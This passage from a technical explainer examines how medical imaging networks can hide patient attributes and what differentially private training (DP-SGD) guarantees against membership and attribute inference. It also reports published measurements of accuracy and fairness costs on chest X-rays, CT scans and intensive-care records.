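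Stadler and colleagues' result guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not which one. The leaked attribute might be a combination of measurements that nobody cares about, so the result doesn't rule out a hospital hiding one named attribute, such as age. For a named attribute, the relevant limit is Zhao and Gordon's.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that the leaking attributes are not always so harmless. Stadler and colleagues used about 13,000 face photographs labelled with twelve attributes, such as smiling and pale skin. For each task, they found the attribute that leaked most from an undefended network and hid it with gradient reversal. A retrained attacker did worse on that attribute, but in every case could still infer another with a larger gain than the network achieved on its own task. Hiding one attribute sometimes made another leak more. A hospital that hides age, sex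 and ethnicity should therefore also test whether its network leaks other attributes that patients would want to keep private.

### Measured costs in medical imaging

The most demanding recent test on medical images comes from Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*. They tried to hide sex in networks that detect fluid in the lungs (oedema) or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) on Stanford's chest X-rays. They removed half of the women who had the disease so that disease rates would differ more between the sexes. Then they trained five new attackers, including three neural networks, on each defended encoder's output and reported the result of the most successful one. Sex was hidden best by *normalising flows*, a non-adversarial method that reshapes the two groups' representations until their distributions match.

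| | Oedema, before and after | Cardiomegaly, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task AUC | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| Attack AUC, sex | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.98 → 0.64 |
| Difference between the sexes in precision | 0.08 → 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Difference between the sexes in calibration | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.07 |

The defence lowered task AUC by only 0.01, but the last two rows show problems that AUC does not measure. After the defence, a positive prediction was much more reliable for one sex than for the other. The calibration row compares predicted risk with the actual rate of disease. For oedema, the error in the average predicted risk differed between men and women by ten percentage points, so a doctor could no longer interpret the same score the same way for both.

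The loss of accuracy was also small partly because the attribute was not fully hidden. On five non-medical datasets about income, occupation, crime, credit and reoffending, Parikh and colleagues hid the attribute more thoroughly, with attack AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, and the task AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.19. They suspect that earlier studies found little loss of accuracy, or even a gain, because those studies had not really removed the information.

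Hiding the attribute only among people with the same outcome reduced the task AUC far less than complete hiding did on those datasets, by at most 0.03, though attack AUCs were as high as 0.74. On the X-rays, it hid sex slightly better than complete hiding did, with the same task AUC. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer complete hiding, but they are concerned with fairness. A hospital that wants to keep age secret may not accept a representation that reveals age through the diagnosis.

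Brown and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy at 25 strengths of gradient reversal and its opposite, which encourages the encoder to reveal the attribute. In networks that detect fluid around the lungs, hiding age more thoroughly reduced the task AUC, even though patients with the condition were only three years older on average than those without it. The undefended encoder revealed little about age. A linear attacker's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age. For race and cardiomegaly, Brown and colleagues found no apparent trade-off, and some networks that revealed less about race diagnosed as accurately as the original.

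Some of the accuracy lost by hiding an attribute may not be worth keeping. When Brown and colleagues removed patients from the training data to strengthen the link between age and disease, the AUC of the network trained without gradient reversal rose from 0.88 to 0.90. That network had learned to rely more on age, and its error rates varied much more with age. Gradient reversal roughly halved that variation and reduced the AUC only slightly. In a hospital where age and disease were less closely related, the extra 0.02 might have disappeared anyway.

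Editing the image is an alternative to changing the representation. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes networks that alter chest X-rays to weaken the signs of age and sex. The study compared six approaches by the diagnostic network's AUC for the patient group it served worst. An editor built on a convolutional network ranked last, while one built on a vision transformer did about as well as using the unedited images.

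### What happens at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how such networks perform at hospitals other than the one whose data they were trained on. On the Boston X-rays, the rate at which undefended networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training could close that gap without much change in task AUC. But networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger calibration gaps, and for some tasks their precision was also lower on average.

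The team then tested the networks on X-rays from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of sixteen combinations of disease and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In the Oxford study, gradient reversal also reduced accuracy only slightly at the outside hospitals, so neither study suggests that hiding an attribute makes diagnosis much worse at new sites.

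The attribute may not stay hidden at other hospitals, because disease rates vary between hospitals. Suppose a hospital trains its encoder on data in which a disease is equally common in younger and older patients, and the representation reveals the disease perfectly but nothing about age. At a hospital where the disease affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, the same encoder gives an attacker an advantage of 0.20. Parikh and colleagues found this effect in non-medical data. When they trained networks on data with equal rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Yang and colleagues tested diagnosis and fairness at other hospitals, but not whether an attacker could recover race, sex or age there. A hospital that adopts someone else's defended encoder would have to run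 that attack on its own patients' records.

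## What does differentially private training guarantee?

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one record in its training data. This limit holds against every attacker, including ones using methods that nobody has invented yet. Training an encoder against a discriminator is meant instead to hide an attribute, and the developer can't be sure that a stronger attacker won't recover it.

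### The definition

Suppose a hospital trains its COVID-19 network on 10,000 records, one per patient. Training involves random choices, so repeating it on the same records would give a slightly different network each time. Training is differentially private if leaving out any one patient and training on the other 9,999 would hardly change the probability of getting any particular kind of network.

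Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. A random procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For the hospital, M is the training procedure and S can be any property of the network, such as predicting at least a 90% chance that the patient has COVID-19. When the patient's record is in the training data, the probability of getting a network with that property is at most e^ε times the probability when it isn't, plus δ. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so including the patient can't make the property much less likely either.

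With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. If 2% of networks trained without the patient would have the property, then between 0.7% and 5.4% of networks trained with the patient would have it. With ε = 0.1, the range is 1.8% to 2.2%. With ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, and the inequality allows any percentage up to 100%.

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) describes differential privacy as a guarantee to the person who supplies the data. It limits how much including that person's data in training can increase their risk of harm.

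The second number, δ, has to be very small. A hospital with 10,000 patients that published the full record of one patient chosen at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because each patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. Training with the method below doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues explain that, for this method, δ is roughly the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε.

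Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so no one can confirm it by inspecting a finished network's weights. A hospital that receives a network has to rely on the developer's account of how they trained it.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to get such a guarantee is to add random noise. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the example of publishing a group's average cholesterol. The noise must be large enough to mask any one person's level but small enough to leave the average useful.

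It is harder to add noise to a finished neural network, because nobody has a good estimate of how far one patient's record can move its weights. Abadi and colleagues point out that enough noise for the worst case would ruin the network. Their method, DP-SGD, adds noise at every training step instead:

1. **Sampling.** Each record enters the batch independently, with a small probability q.
2. **Per-record gradients.** The software computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
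3. **Clipping.** If a gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the software shrinks it to length C. In symbols, it divides the gradient g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
4. **Noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients. To each entry of the sum it adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, where σ is the *noise multiplier*.
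5. **Averaging and update.** The software divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
6. **Accounting.** A program called an *accountant* works out how much of the privacy budget the training has used so far.

Here is one update for an invented network with two weights, both equal to 1. The batch has three patients, C and σ are both 1, and the step size is 0.5.

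| | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient 1 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Patient 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Patient 3 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Sum | (4.9, 3.4) | | (1.7, 1.0) |

Suppose the random noise is (−0.5, 0.8). The noisy sum is then (1.2, 1.8), and dividing by 3 gives (0.4, 0.6). The weights move from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.7). Ordinary training would have moved them to about (0.18, 0.43), mostly because of patient 3.

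Clipping reduces the change in the sum from removing patient 3 from a vector of length 5 to one of length 1, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. Someone who saw the new weights could not tell with much confidence whether patient 3 was in the batch. The software would add the same amount of noise to the sum for a larger batch, so dividing by the batch size would leave less noise in the average.

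The order of the last steps affects the amount of noise. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of the medical literature, gives a formula that adds the noise after averaging and doesn't divide it by the batch size. With the same σ, that would put three times as much noise into this update and 128 times as much into one with a batch of 128.

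Clipping also restricts the design of the network, because each gradient must depend on only one record. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values using the other images in the batch. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues replaced it with a method that treats each image separately.

### Adding up the loss over many steps

Each noisy update reveals a little about the batch, and training can take many thousands of updates. The simplest way to account for this is to add up the ε and δ of every step, which gives a valid bound but greatly overstates the total privacy loss.

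A better method starts from the *privacy loss* of a step, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed update's probability with the patient's record in the data and its probability without it. The noise makes the patient's presence look more likely in some steps and less likely in others, so much of this evidence cancels out and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues' *moments accountant* tracks how widely the loss can vary at each step, adds up the results, and converts the total into ε and δ at the end.

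"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with 10,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 4, a 1% chance of each record entering a batch, and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The moments accountant lets the developer prove a stronger privacy guarantee, but the patients are equally safe in both cases because the training and the noise are the same.

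Random sampling provides much of the protection. A given patient's record enters only about 100 of those 10,000 batches, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. The accountant's figure is therefore correct only if the software samples records as the accountant assumes. Abadi and colleagues note that developers usually shuffle the records and split them into batches because this is faster, but the proof assumes an independent random draw for every record.

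Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show how a hospital would use the accountant. They trained a network on 153,502 chest X-rays for 150 passes through the data, or about 180,000 updates. They chose the privacy budget in advance and calculated the noise that would use it up exactly on the last update. They report a sampling rate of 0.31 for a second network, which detects pancreatic cancer on CT scans. They calculated this rate as 512 out of 1,625 scans, but only 975 of those were in the training set. If each batch contained about 512 training scans, the rate was 0.53 and the guarantee was weaker than reported.

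### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker with the finished network and a patient's record has to answer "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of networks that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If the patient's record was in the training data, the probability of getting a network in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

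true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker decides. The guarantee assumes an attacker who knows the training method and every record except the one in question (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*). Abadi and colleagues also allow the attacker to have chosen all the other records. The limit applies to each patient separately, so a low average can't hide a few highly exposed patients, as it did in the audits of undefended models.

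At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, a budget of ε = 1 allows a true-positive rate of at most 2.718 × 0.1% + 0.001%, or about 0.27%. With ε = 8, the same formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100%. Swapping the two datasets gives a second inequality, but it only lowers the maximum to 99.97%.

In practice, DP-SGD with ε = 8 protects patients much better than this. A single pair of ε and δ is an incomplete summary of the method, which satisfies a different ε for every δ. Dong and colleagues replace the pair with a curve that gives the highest possible true-positive rate at each false-positive rate. For Gaussian noise, one number, μ, determines the whole curve:

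true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. It is as if the attacker saw a single number for each patient, drawn from a normal curve centred on 0 for non-members and on μ for members, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Dong and colleagues also prove which pairs of ε and δ correspond to a given μ:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

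*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) uses this to convert common budgets. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 8 corresponds to μ = 1.67. Putting 8 and 1.67 into the formula above gives δ ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁵, which matches 10⁻⁵ to within rounding.

To wrongly name only 0.1% of non-members as members, the attacker must set the threshold at 3.09. A member's number has a 7.8% chance of exceeding this threshold, which is 1.42 standard deviations above the member's mean of 1.67. The original inequality gives the same answer with a better choice of ε and δ. Training with μ = 1.67 also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 3.77 and δ = 0.035, and e^3.77 × 0.1% + 3.5% is about 7.8%.

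The table gives the limits for four budgets, all at δ = 10⁻⁵ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last two columns show the largest share of accusations that could be correct.

| ε | μ | Limit from the single pair | Gaussian limit | Correct accusations if 10% of candidates are members | Correct accusations if 1% are members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 21% | 2% |
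| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% | 35% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 63% | 13% |
| 8 | 1.67 | None | 7.8% | 90% | 44% |

Without a defence, the likelihood-ratio attack had an 82% chance of identifying the invented patient with the unusual X-ray at the same false-positive rate. Private training at ε = 8 would reduce this to at most 7.8%. It also limits the patient-level AUC that Knolle and colleagues used in their audit to at most Φ(μ/√2), which is 0.88 at ε = 8 and 0.58 at ε = 1.

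An attacker who makes fewer accusations can be more certain of each one. According to Kulynych and Honkela's figures for μ = 1, the true-positive rate can reach 9 times the false-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%, 18 times when it is 0.1%, and 55 times when it is 0.001%.

The Gaussian limit depends on the kind of noise, so a hospital can't work it out from ε and δ alone. Publishing one random patient's record satisfies a very small ε and δ, but no Gaussian limit applies to it, because the attacker is sometimes certain. Gomez and colleagues found that DP-SGD stays close to a Gaussian curve if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. They recommend computing μ from the training run's settings. For a published classifier of everyday photographs with a reported ε of 8, they calculated μ = 1.57. That μ limits an attacker to a true-positive rate of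 61% at a false-positive rate of 10%, whereas the reported ε and δ alone would allow more than 99.9%.

Reporting μ also avoids the common mistake of comparing models by ε alone when their δ differs. With Gaussian noise, a model with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) offers more privacy than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31), even though its ε is larger.

### Missing attributes and reconstructed images

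The same curve limits other attacks on patients in the training data. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker's chance of success with the model is at most the curve's value at a false-positive rate equal to their chance of success without it.

Suppose an attacker is trying to fill in a training patient's genotype.

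| Chance of a correct guess without the model | Highest chance with the model, ε = 1 | Highest chance with the model, ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 61% | 95% |
| 10% | 16% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 2% |

A privacy budget of ε = 8 gives little protection against an attacker choosing between two equally likely values, but substantial protection against one who starts with almost no idea what the value is.

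Reconstructing a whole image is closer to the last row. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) calculated limits for a network trained on 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. A worst-case attacker, who already has the target photograph, could succeed with a probability of at most 1.2% at ε = 8 and 22% at ε = 20. The team also ran an attack that did not start with the photographs, and it recovered none of them, even at ε = 1,000,000,000.

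Ziller and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use some differential privacy even if they can't use a small ε. They argue that membership inference has little practical relevance, since the attacker must already have the patient's record. A network trained at an HIV clinic is an exception and needs an ε small enough to hide membership.

### One image or one patient

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but a patient may have many records. A guarantee can cover a single record or all of a patient's records, and the same ε means different things in the two cases. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported both kinds of guarantee in one study. Their chest X-ray dataset had 193,311 images of 45,016 patients, about four each, and the guarantee was per image. Their CT dataset had one scan per patient, so its guarantee was per patient.

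Dong and colleagues prove that if training has a Gaussian limit of μ for one record, the limit for a group of k records is kμ. The table applies this result to a patient with several X-rays in the training data, again with δ = 10⁻⁵ for a single image and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| X-rays of the patient | Highest true-positive rate, ε = 1 per image | Highest true-positive rate, ε = 8 per image |
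| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.54% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 35% | 100% |

Per-image differential privacy at ε = 8 therefore guarantees almost nothing to a patient with four X-rays. These upper limits allow for the case where all the images push the weights in the same direction. The real risk may be lower, but the guarantee doesn't prove that it is. Patients with long illnesses have the most images, so a per-image guarantee protects them least.

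Kulynych and colleagues point out that the datasets in the definition should differ by all the data about one person. A hospital could achieve this by training on only one image per patient, or by sampling patients instead of images and clipping the combined gradient of each patient's images to length C. Anyone comparing two private models needs to know whether each ε applies to a single image or to all of a patient's data.

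### Queries after training

Once the hospital has trained the network with DP-SGD, it can answer any number of queries, publish the weights, compress the network or build it into an app without weakening the guarantee. Dong and colleagues prove that any further computation on a differentially private result, known as *post-processing*, is at least as private as the result itself, provided it doesn't use the original data again. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has all the weights, so it also holds against one who sees only the network's answers, which contain nothing about the training data that wasn't already in the weights.

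Mohammadi and colleagues state this correctly in the theory section of their review. In the discussion, however, they write that repeated queries gradually consume the privacy budget and could let a malicious user cancel out some of the noise. They recommend giving each user a budget and refusing queries once it runs out. This advice is wrong for a network trained with DP-SGD, because the noise is already fixed in the weights and repeating a query returns the same answer. It does apply to a system that goes back to the patients' records for each answer, or that adds fresh noise to each prediction of a model trained without differential privacy.

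Using the training records again consumes more budget. If the hospital trains a second network on the same patients and releases both, the simple rule is to add the two budgets. Two networks with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ together satisfy ε = 2 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Updating the old network with the same records also consumes budget, as does using those records to choose a threshold for its predictions. If the hospital adjusts the network with new patients' records, the original patients keep their protection, but the new ones have none unless this step is also private.

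### What lies outside the guarantee

A model trained with differential privacy can still reveal facts about the population, such as the link between a pattern of blood results and COVID-19. The guarantee doesn't prevent an attacker from using that link to infer a training patient's infection, because the inference would work almost as well without the patient's record in the training data.

The table on missing attributes has the same limitation. Its starting chance is for an attacker who already knows all the other training records, and therefore how blood markers and genotypes correlate in those patients. An outsider without this knowledge starts with a worse guess and can learn the correlation from the network. The outsider's guess can therefore improve by more than the table seems to allow, even though the network reveals little about the patient's own record.

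The guarantee also does not cover a query patient. DP-SGD adds noise to the weights during training, not to the records that clinicians later run through the network. If the patient never contributed data, the two datasets in the definition don't differ by that patient's record, so the inequality doesn't limit what the patient's representation reveals. An encoder trained with a very small ε could still reveal a query patient's age and sex in full.

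The hospital still has to protect the original records. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists security as a separate hazard because differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data. A thief who copies the hospital's database gets the records without any noise.

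## What does differential privacy cost in diagnostic accuracy, and for which patients?

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies of differential privacy published up to March 2025. Models usually stayed close to their normal accuracy at privacy budgets near ε = 10, but often lost much of it near ε = 1. The loss depended heavily on the type of data.

| Data and task | Measure | No privacy | ε of about 8 | Stricter budget |
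| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, eight findings | AUC | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.850 at ε = 1.06 |
| Abdominal CT, pancreatic cancer | AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.956 at ε = 1.06 |
| Skin photographs, need for immediate treatment | Matthews correlation | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.16 at ε = 1 |
| Voice recordings, speech disorders | Accuracy | 99% | 95% | 88% at ε = 0.9 |
| Intensive-care records, death | AUC | 0.82 | Not tested | 0.60 at ε = 3.5 |

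The Matthews correlation is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The X-ray and CT figures come from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. The skin figures come from *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), and the intensive-care figures from *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020). The speech figures are the review's summary of *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024). The review's last author led the X-ray, CT and speech studies, so the review isn't an independent check on them.

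Because the models are scored on different measures, we compare them by how much of their margin over random guessing they kept. At the strictest privacy budgets in the table, the X-ray network kept 88% of its margin and the CT network kept 92%. The skin and intensive-care models kept about 30%.

Equal values of ε don't mean equal protection here either. The CT study used δ = 0.001, compared with 0.000006 for the X-rays. If the Gaussian limit applies to both, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could identify up to 16% of members in the CT data at ε = 8, but only 7% in the X-ray data at nearly the same ε. The X-ray figure is also per image, not per patient.

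### Results by age and sex

A network learns less about types of patients who are rare in its training data, and researchers expected differential privacy to make this worse. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this on X-rays from a hospital in Aachen, using 153,502 images for training and 39,809 for testing. The network had first trained, without differential privacy, on 210,652 X-rays from Boston.

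| Patients | Share of training images | AUC, no privacy | AUC, ε = 7.89 | AUC, ε = 0.29 | Loss at ε = 0.29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 66% | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 0.068 |
| Women | 34% | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 | 0.062 |
| Under 30 | 3% | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 | 0.052 |
| 30 to 59 | 28% | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.058 |
| 60 to 69 | 24% | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 | 0.067 |
| 70 to 79 | 32% | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 | 0.071 |
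| 80 and over | 14% | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.069 |

Patients under 30, the smallest group, lost the least diagnostic accuracy and were also the easiest to diagnose. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that younger patients cooperate better during X-rays, which gives cleaner images.

Across the eight findings, how hard a finding was to detect also seemed to matter more than how many X-rays showed it. The drop in AUC at ε = 7.89 had almost no correlation with the number of X-rays showing the finding (0.06). Findings that the ordinary network already detected less accurately tended to lose more (correlation 0.44), but with only eight findings, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

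The CT network was trained on only 975 scans, without pretraining. Differential privacy lowered its AUC by 0.002 for men and 0.009 for women at ε = 8, and by 0.12 and 0.14 at ε = 0.29, the strictest privacy setting. At that setting, accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 percentage points lower than for the others, compared with 0.3 points lower without differential privacy. That quarter had only 79 test patients, so the exact figure is uncertain, but no age group had a gap above two points without differential privacy.

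Few other studies have checked results by patient group. Mohammadi and colleagues list five, including those discussed here. In the speech study, training with differential privacy hurt results for some age groups more than others.

### Why rare patterns are lost first

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum, and both steps impair the learning of rare patterns most. Suppose a batch contains 100 X-rays. Of these, 98 show a common sign, and each contributes a gradient of 1 to one of the network's weights. The other two show a rare disease that the network gets badly wrong, and each contributes a gradient of 5 to a second weight.

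| | Push from the common sign | Push from the rare disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sum | 98 | 10 |
| Sum after clipping to a length of 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Typical size of the noise, with a noise multiplier of 4 | 4 | 4 |

The update contains a clear signal about the common sign and almost none about the rare disease. Clipping removes four-fifths of the rare patients' influence because the network had the most to learn from them, which made their gradients the largest. Noise averages out over many updates, but each extra update uses some of the privacy budget, so a developer can't simply train for longer.

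The guarantee also limits how much any training method can learn from patients with a rare disease. The Gaussian limit is kμ for k patients who share the disease, just as it is for one patient's k X-rays. Suppose 10% of networks trained without any of these k patients would recognise the disease in a particular new patient. The table gives the highest possible share of networks that would recognise it if training included them.

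| Training patients with the disease | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 65% |
| 4 | 42% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, a network therefore can't reliably learn a disease from four cases, whatever its design. With a few dozen cases, this limit almost disappears. Much of the accuracy that real networks lose must come from inefficient training, which developers can improve.

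Small groups are at a disadvantage only if the network has to learn a pattern specific to them. Pneumonia probably looks much the same at 25 as at 50, so a network can learn to spot it in young patients from X-rays of patients of all ages. That may be another reason the network did well on the young patients in Aachen.

### Steep losses on intensive-care records

Suriyakumar and colleagues report much worse results. They used the records of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict death, a stay of more than three days, and the start of treatment with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They tested their models on patients from later years.

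| Prediction | Model | AUC, no privacy | AUC, private | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Death | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Long stay | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Vasopressors | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Vasopressors | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.7 |

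Predictions of death, the rarest outcome, lost the most accuracy, even though the vasopressor models had stricter privacy budgets. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that simple models lose less accuracy under private training, but the neural network lost less when predicting long stays. They had also hoped that private models would be more robust to yearly changes in hospital practice, but found no significant link between privacy and robustness.

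Standard fairness measures showed no wider gap between Black and white patients with differential privacy. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that the private models predicted too poorly for any gap to show. They therefore used the logistic regression for death to estimate how much each group of training patients helped or harmed predictions for test patients. Strict privacy changed the most helpful group from patients who had died to those who had survived. For Black test patients, it also changed the most helpful group from Black to white training patients.

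Suriyakumar and colleagues call this an unfair influence of large groups, but the evidence is weak. The estimates varied far more between test patients than between groups. Under strict privacy, Black training patients still had a slightly helpful average effect on Black test patients (0.12), while white training patients had a harmful one (−0.40). The model also had an AUC of 0.60, too low for a hospital to want to use it.

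Their result for chest X-rays is harder to explain. A network that detected fourteen conditions in 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell from an AUC of 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84. The AUC was still 0.51 at ε = 174,000, which guarantees practically no privacy. Ziller and colleagues trained a network on less than a tenth as many skin photographs, and it kept more than 80% of its Matthews correlation at ε = 20. The NIH network probably failed because of how it was trained, not because private training on so many X-rays is impossible.

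### The starting point matters most for X-rays

In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network from five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections, including the same NIH images. The networks were trained to detect four conditions and to identify X-rays with no finding. On the NIH images at ε ≤ 1, a network pretrained on everyday photographs had an AUC of 0.59, and one pretrained on Boston X-rays had 0.74. Without differential privacy, their AUCs were much closer, at 0.76 and 0.79.

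The table gives averages over all five collections. For the outside-hospital column, the team trained the network on four collections and tested it on the fifth. The last column gives the AUC for the sex or age group on which the network performed worst.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 1, outside hospital | ε ≤ 1, worst-served group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.510 | 0.498 |
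| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.613 |
| 1.7 billion unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Boston X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.782 |
| Boston X-rays, with private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.706 | 0.697 |

A network pretrained on X-rays needs only small changes to suit a new hospital, so it depends less on noisy updates. Networks pretrained on Boston X-rays reached their best performance at ε ≤ 1 after an average of 19 passes through the data, compared with 39 for networks pretrained on photographs. Pretraining on X-rays helped most where data were scarce. On a Vietnamese collection with 12,000 training images, strict privacy cut the AUC from 0.885 to 0.594 for networks pretrained on photographs, but only from 0.943 to 0.905 for those pretrained on Boston X-rays.

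Even with the best starting point, average sensitivity fell from 81% to 78% and specificity from 78% to 72%, a difference doctors would notice. The drop in specificity means about 60 extra false alarms for every 1,000 X-rays without a given finding.

The comparison somewhat favours the Boston networks, which had already trained on the same five labels and used half the learning rate of the others in private training. In seven of the 100 private runs, all from a Boston starting point, the network performed best after a single pass through the training data, so the hospital's own patients contributed little to those seven networks.

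Ordinary pretraining also leaves the Boston patients unprotected. If a hospital releases a network pretrained on their X-rays, the hospital's privacy budget covers only its own patients. Pretraining with differential privacy, at ε = 7.93, protects the Boston patients too. It lowered the final AUC by about 0.05, but when the later training used ε ≤ 1, the result was still better than with pretraining on photographs or web images.

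#### Accuracy at outside hospitals

An earlier study, *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2023), had suggested that strict privacy barely reduces accuracy at a new hospital. The researchers trained networks on each of the same five collections and tested each network on the other four. At ε of about 1, average AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.71 on the NIH images and from 0.75 to 0.74 on the Stanford ones, and did not change on the other three. Within sex and age groups, AUC with and without privacy mostly differed by about 0.01. The main exception was patients over 70 in the Vietnamese collection, whose AUC was 0.04 lower with privacy, but there were only 149 of them.

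The study found no significant difference in average AUC for any collection, but each average covers only four networks, so a small difference could have gone undetected. AUC for an enlarged heart did fall significantly, from 0.83 to 0.81. Every network had also been pretrained on Boston X-rays. In the 2026 experiment, all the pretrained networks averaged between 0.785 and 0.803 at outside hospitals when trained without differential privacy. At ε ≤ 1, those pretrained on Boston X-rays therefore lost between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with at least 0.156 for those pretrained on photographs. The earlier finding is roughly right for networks pretrained on X-rays, but not for private training in general.

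The type of X-ray also matters. When the team held out the Aachen images, most of which come from intensive care, networks that started from photographs did slightly better at ε ≤ 1 (0.674) than those that started from the Boston X-rays, which come from an emergency department (0.662).

#### Gaps between groups can mislead

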